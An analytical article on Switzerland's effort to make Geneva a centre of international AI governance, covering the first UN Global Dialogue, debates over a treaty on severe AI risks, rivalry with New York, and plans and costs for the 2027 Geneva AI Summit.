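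The Scientific Panel presented its first report at the Dialogue where Rösti spoke. According to IISD, the Panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. If this is right, governments that wait for harm before they regulate will always be late. A country's own laws also cannot protect it from a dangerous model that a company develops elsewhere.

Under the Swiss principles of 2023, new international law is justified where it is necessary. The finding that existing protections are falling behind makes that necessity easier to show, but it does not prove that the world needs a treaty. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and better national laws or more safety work by companies might also help safeguards catch up.

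Political pressure grew during the autumn. In September, 22 heads of state and government urged stricter international oversight of especially capable AI systems, though critics called their plan a sham solution, according to Reich's *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (2026). In October, the UN Human Rights Council warned of the threats from AI in its first resolution on the subject, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). Switzerland is a member of the Council until the end of 2027, but it is unclear whether it supported the resolution.

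The priorities Guterres set out in July included "red lines", meaning things no one may do with AI, although Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists "human rights" instead. On 23 November he went further, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

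A year is very little time for this. Governments needed eleven months just to settle the terms of two bodies that cannot make rules. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the call. The deadline does fit the calendar, though, because the second Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the start of the General Assembly session that will review the Compact all fall between May and September 2027.

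### Does existing law reach the most capable systems?

The disagreement is about whether existing law covers the worst things the most capable AI systems might do. Swiss officials have a good answer when a government uses AI to attack, spy or discriminate, because existing law binds that government. Their answer is weaker when the danger comes from a company's model, especially one not yet released.

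Some existing law is relevant even there. Governments must protect people from human rights abuses by companies, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. This arguably covers a government that knowingly lets a company run a dangerous system. But these duties are general and don't set the capability level at which a model needs testing, give anyone the right to inspect it, or settle who can order a company to stop. A court would most likely apply them after the damage, which is too late if the damage is catastrophic.

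The Framework Convention's exemption for research could cover a powerful model during development, unless testing threatens rights, democracy or the rule of law. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security. These exemptions make sense in a human rights treaty that many governments can join, but they leave room for a separate agreement on severe risks.

The best argument against such an agreement is that the United States and China might not join it. Together they have about 90% of the world's AI capacity, according to Corriere del Ticino, and Rösti acknowledged that Switzerland has little influence compared with them. A strict treaty without them would mostly bind countries that don't build the most capable systems. The strongest case for Rösti's approach is that a few modest rules accepted by both countries might do more good.

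Some people in Geneva are more hopeful. On 10 July 2026 Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), welcomed a report proposing a global compact on extreme AI risks and praised it for highlighting an emerging consensus on practical safeguards (GCSP, *Speech*, 2026). Greminger is a former Swiss diplomat, but he was speaking for his centre, not the government.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the lower house, and 14 colleagues filed a motion during parliament's autumn session. They wanted the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November but shared part of the sponsors' concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

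The government's opposition to the motion is good evidence that it doesn't want to commit to seeking such a treaty at the summit. It is weaker evidence that the government thinks existing law is enough, since the government could also oppose the motion because it expects the talks to fail or wants flexibility as host. As a member of the Federal Council, Cassis has to defend the decision whatever he thinks of it.

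Parliament could override the government's position, because a motion passed by both chambers is binding. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of the lower house from every parliamentary group have called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of that chamber, wrote in late November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). But members who want the summit to deal with these risks may not want a binding treaty, and the motion would need a majority that does.

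## The case for Geneva and the case against it

Switzerland wants governments to work on new AI rules in Geneva, wherever those rules come from. Cassis has argued for the city in two speeches, one at the summit of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tries to foresee scientific advances so that diplomats can prepare for them, and the other at Geneva Day, an event during the World Economic Forum in Davos.

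AI was a small part of both speeches. In *Geopolitik des Wissens* (2025), the GESDA speech of 15 October, Cassis named quantum computing, neurotechnology and synthetic biology as fields that move faster than politics, but not AI. In *Geneva Day* (2026), delivered on 20 January, he mentioned AI once, as an area that needs closer links between science and diplomacy. His claims are about Geneva in general, and other Swiss officials have applied them to AI.

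In Davos, Cassis called Geneva a "laboratory" for new forms of cooperation. He said few places combine "historical legitimacy, technical expertise, stability, operational capacity, and openness" as it does. He also presented the government's host-state strategy for 2026 to 2029, which parliament had approved the month before. The strategy has four pillars: a neutral and open setting for talks, buildings and digital infrastructure, partnerships (including with business and philanthropy), and the governance of new technologies.

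### Agencies in Geneva, decisions in New York

The simplest argument for Geneva is that many of the people who would do the work are already there. Rösti told the AI for Good summit in July 2026 that "nowhere else" has such a concentration of international organisations, scientific expertise, humanitarian actors and diplomatic institutions.

*Geneva Liaison* (2024), from the Office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, listed 42 international organisations and more than 420 NGOs in Geneva. They include the ITU, the standards bodies ISO and IEC, the World Trade Organization and the UN human rights office. A diplomat can consult all of them locally on whether a proposed AI standard would restrict trade or weaken privacy.

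The same document lists permanent missions from 177 states, so most governments can attend a Geneva meeting without flying anyone in. But at least 16 of the UN's 193 members have no mission there, and these are probably among the small or poor countries that Switzerland wanted to spare extra costs. Cassis said Swiss support for Geneva includes investment in "universal representation", which suggests the government knows about the gap.

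The main objection to Geneva is that governments take the political decisions in New York. The General Assembly, which created both AI bodies, meets there. Two New York-based ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired even the Geneva session of the Dialogue.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The General Assembly chose Geneva for 2026 and New York for 2027 from the start, so Geneva did not lose the meeting. The paragraph of the resolution reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) names no venue after 2027, so Geneva is not guaranteed another session.

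Swiss officials have worried for some time about New York as a rival to Geneva. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, a 2025 draft paper from DETEC and the FDFA, warned that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Officials drafted it for the Federal Council in the names of Rösti and Cassis, and the government later released it under its freedom of information law. The warning is much blunter than anything in Cassis's two speeches.

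### What became of the request for a UN technology office

In its April 2023 submission on the Compact, Switzerland said it was ready to work towards "a Geneva-based presence" of the technology envoy's office. A year later it got a small one, which the envoy's office planned as a two-year project starting on 1 May 2024, with a budget of $573,370 for liaison officers in Geneva. About $424,000 of this was for staff, enough for a few people at most. The officers' job was to keep Geneva and New York informed of each other's work, especially on the Compact and the WSIS review.

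Switzerland probably paid for at least part of the liaison project. The Digital Cooperation Fund (2025), the UN fund that financed the project, recorded a Swiss contribution of about $780,000 in February 2024, three months before the project began. Switzerland had paid the whole amount by the end of 2025, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The contribution exceeded the project's cost, but the accounts do not tie the money to any one project.

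The Digital Cooperation Fund (2026) still included the project in its report for 2025. By then the envoy's office had become the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* lists it at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The address confirms a presence in Geneva, but not how many staff work there or what they are authorized to decide.

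Switzerland next tried to connect the two cities in April 2026, when it organised a consultation with the ITU before the first Dialogue. The European Union told the meeting that interaction between New York and Geneva was "key for the success" of the Dialogue. But it also said that diplomats had recently discussed the structure in New York, and that it would submit its written proposals there. Geneva's missions and organisations were able to give their views, but on a plan that was already well advanced in New York.

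### What the first Dialogue produced

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the Co-Chairs' Summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Other counts differ widely. At an event just after the Dialogue, the co-chairs themselves spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service counted over 4,200 from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

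By any of these counts, far more countries attended than had joined the non-UN AI initiatives that the Advisory Body examined. It is less clear how much of this was due to Geneva, because every UN member was invited, the subject was prominent, and New York might have drawn as many. The session in May 2027 will allow a rough comparison.

Geneva's more distinctive contribution was the other events held there that week. The AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum took place in the city at about the same time. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also hosted a discussion of a possible global compact on extreme AI risks, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

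The study presented there compared efforts to reduce AI risks in the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. It found convergence in areas including testing models before release, protecting their trained parameters, and reporting incidents. Participants also discussed how small states and campaigners had won a ban on landmines. Swiss officials have this kind of exchange in mind when they praise the city's mix of humanitarian and security expertise, although it was not part of the intergovernmental talks.

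The Dialogue's own result was modest. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills decides which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
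- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these. Tech Policy Press' *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* warned beforehand that consensus on AI governance "was never its purpose". Smaller groups went further that summer. A French-led meeting of advanced economies produced commitments on child safety, including joint measures against AI-generated abuse material, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Meetings open to every country have more legitimacy but usually have to accept weaker commitments.

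Some participants also wanted more influence over the Dialogue. At the event described by the Global Network Initiative, the FDFA said groups outside government must be involved from the start. Those groups then asked for more transparency about who shapes the agenda and for more than symbolic participation.

### Science and computing power

Cassis told the GESDA summit that science should be "a bridge between nations". He wanted Geneva to be a hub for "anticipatory governance", in which governments prepare for a technology before it is widely used. He cited the Security Council statement on science that Switzerland had secured in 2024 and announced a follow-up meeting on quantum computing. GESDA was starting a project on brain-computer interfaces.

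This approach would suit AI, where governments often react late. But the UN's main channel between AI researchers and diplomats is the Scientific Panel, which has no special tie to Geneva and whose next report will go to the Dialogue in New York.

Switzerland has offered other countries practical help as well as advice. In January 2024, the FDFA and the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with foreign partners. It gives researchers access to two powerful supercomputers, according to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024). State Secretary Fasel said that researchers in developing countries were at "a significant disadvantage" without such machines.

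ICAIN's first three pilot projects, with the African organisation Data Science Africa, used AI to help farmers cope with climate change. Another was planned to check the quality of weather data. ICAIN addresses the same inequality in computing power that the Dialogue's co-chairs later described, and it may win Switzerland more goodwill than another conference would. Tech Policy Press argued that influence now comes as much from practical engagement as from diplomatic rhetoric, but its example was China's investment in developing countries, which is far larger than ICAIN's three pilot projects.

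The 2025 draft also presented a language model that ETH Zurich and EPFL were then training as a contribution to transparent and trustworthy AI. The two universities released it that September as Apertus, and outsiders can inspect both the model and its training data. Apertus can't match the strongest American or Chinese systems, but it shows that a public institution can build a model openly.

Both projects strengthen Switzerland's claim to be a serious partner on AI, but they do little to show that the work belongs in Geneva, since ETH is in Zurich and EPFL is in Lausanne. The International Geneva AI Innovation Programme is more closely tied to the city because it supports AI projects for organisations there. Fasel mentioned both the programme and a cybersecurity centre for international organisations and NGOs in an interview for the FDFA's *Digital International Geneva* (2026).

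### Paying to keep Geneva international

In June 2025 the Federal Council announced a package of 269 million francs for International Geneva. *International Geneva*, from Dodis, the research centre that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, attributes the package to the financial difficulties of the city's international organisations and to growing competition between states to host them. The package is for these organisations in general, most of which do not work mainly on AI.

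The next month, the FDFA's deputy state secretary, reading a speech for Economics Minister Guy Parmelin, told the AI for Good summit that the money would "stabilise and strengthen" Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025), the speech described the multilateral system as under political and financial strain. It also set Geneva a new aim of becoming a "technology deployment hub" where people develop and launch practical tools as well as discuss rules.

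UN budget cuts are a serious problem for this plan because Geneva's main asset is its concentration of organisations, and its case weakens whenever one of them cuts or moves staff. The 2025 draft blamed the new US administration's policy for the shrinking of international centres, including Geneva. In Davos, Cassis said of the cuts that "doing good with less" was a responsibility and a chance to do better. Smaller budgets may well make some organisations more efficient, but they can also leave fewer experts for AI meetings to draw on.

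At a Swiss Press Club panel in Geneva, Schneider acknowledged that New York, the Gulf states and European cities were also trying to become centres of digital policy, often with more resources than Switzerland, Digital Watch reported. He wanted Switzerland to use its own resources and partnerships more strategically.

An agency can keep its head office in Geneva while most of its jobs go elsewhere. Kevin Kohler, a security analyst at ETH Zurich, gave an example in an article for Swissinfo. The UN's computing centre has had its headquarters in Geneva since 1971, but its office in Valencia, opened in 2012, had become by far its largest. Spain helped pay for the Valencia office, although the country has no large UN community and, unlike Switzerland, no explicit strategy for strengthening the digital side of such a community.

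Cassis said the Swiss package includes investment in data infrastructure and digital solutions, which addresses part of this criticism. Whether it is enough depends partly on what richer competitors offer.

### A summit outside the UN

Geneva will host another large AI meeting, the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. It belongs to a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and is separate from the Global Dialogue.

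| | Global Dialogue | AI summit series |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A General Assembly resolution | An informal arrangement between host governments |
| Choice of venue | The General Assembly decides | The current host helps to choose the next |
| Geneva meeting | 6 and 7 July 2026 | 21 and 22 June 2027 |
| Following meeting | New York, May 2027 | United Arab Emirates, 2028 |
| Participation | All UN member states, with groups outside government | By invitation to the main event |

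Switzerland had to campaign to host the summit. The draft papers describe rival bids and repeated approaches to India, whose government had the main say. A draft budget from December 2025 set aside 130,000 francs to secure the event, including a stand and a Swiss reception in New Delhi. Parmelin, by then president, announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Geneva would host the summit and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

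The planners wanted to hold the summit alongside the ITU's AI for Good meeting. This would save money and, in their view, anchor AI governance more firmly in Geneva. They also proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government, whose security would cost several million francs more. The 2025 draft put the cost at about 5 million francs, compared with about 43 million for the Bletchley Park summit. By August 2026 the estimate was about 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

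The summit's official theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who headed the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva until 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. Preliminary events called "Road to Geneva" will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society, according to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Swiss officials describe the summit as a complement to the UN's work. In New Delhi, Schneider promised to build on existing processes and not duplicate them (*From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). He named the Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good, UNESCO's meetings on AI ethics and the OECD, but did not mention the Global Dialogue or the Scientific Panel. He also argued that no single institution could govern AI, just as none governs engines, which are subject to thousands of technical, legal and social norms depending on their use.

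Rösti, not Cassis, spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition at the Dialogue in July 2026, La Télé reported. He said Switzerland wanted the summit to link norm-making with science, technology and practical uses, and to pay particular attention to participation by developing countries.

The timing makes this possible, because the summit comes seven weeks after the New York session and before the UN review of the Compact. But no UN body has to act on any agreement reached at the summit. Switzerland's campaign to host a summit outside the UN is also in some tension with its 2024 warning about too many AI meetings. Swiss officials could reply that the series already existed and that another country would have held the summit anyway.

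### Can a host with interests mediate?

In Davos, Cassis described Geneva as a place that "keeps dialogue possible" when it seems impossible, and promised a neutral and predictable setting. Fasel made a similar case but emphasized the role of companies, which he said have to be part of the discussion because they own and operate most digital technology. He cited the Geneva Dialogue, a Swiss initiative on cybersecurity in which companies and other non-state groups discuss their responsibilities. It led to the Geneva Manual, which now serves as a basis for talks between states.

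The best Swiss example of mediation on AI is Schneider's work on the Framework Convention, which 55 countries negotiated. Because those talks took place in Strasbourg, they give good reason to want a Swiss chair but little reason to insist on Geneva.

Switzerland also has a stake in the outcome. According to the 2025 draft, the summit should present the country as a strong location for AI innovation, encourage Swiss companies to use AI and promote a form of international governance that serves Swiss economic interests. The business association digitalswitzerland wants the summit to help Swiss companies "capitalise on it". These aims are ordinary for a host, and France similarly wanted to use the 2025 Paris summit to show itself off as a technology centre. Given these interests, other governments should treat Swiss praise of Geneva as advocacy.

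Sponsorship is a more specific concern. Under the planners' draft offer, companies and other partners that paid at least 250,000 francs would get a speaker's place in a session of the official programme. In August 2026 the Federal Council said that financial contributions would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The offer is compatible with that assurance, since a speaker does not set the agenda, but a place on a panel is still access that most NGOs can't afford.

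Hosting gives Switzerland some influence, because it can choose the summit's theme, decide whom to invite and give a subject such as severe AI risks more or less time. But it can't make the United States and China agree, and it becomes less useful as a mediator if it pushes too hard for its own preferences. Schneider accepted this limit in New Delhi when he said of the Swiss role, "We will only be the facilitators".
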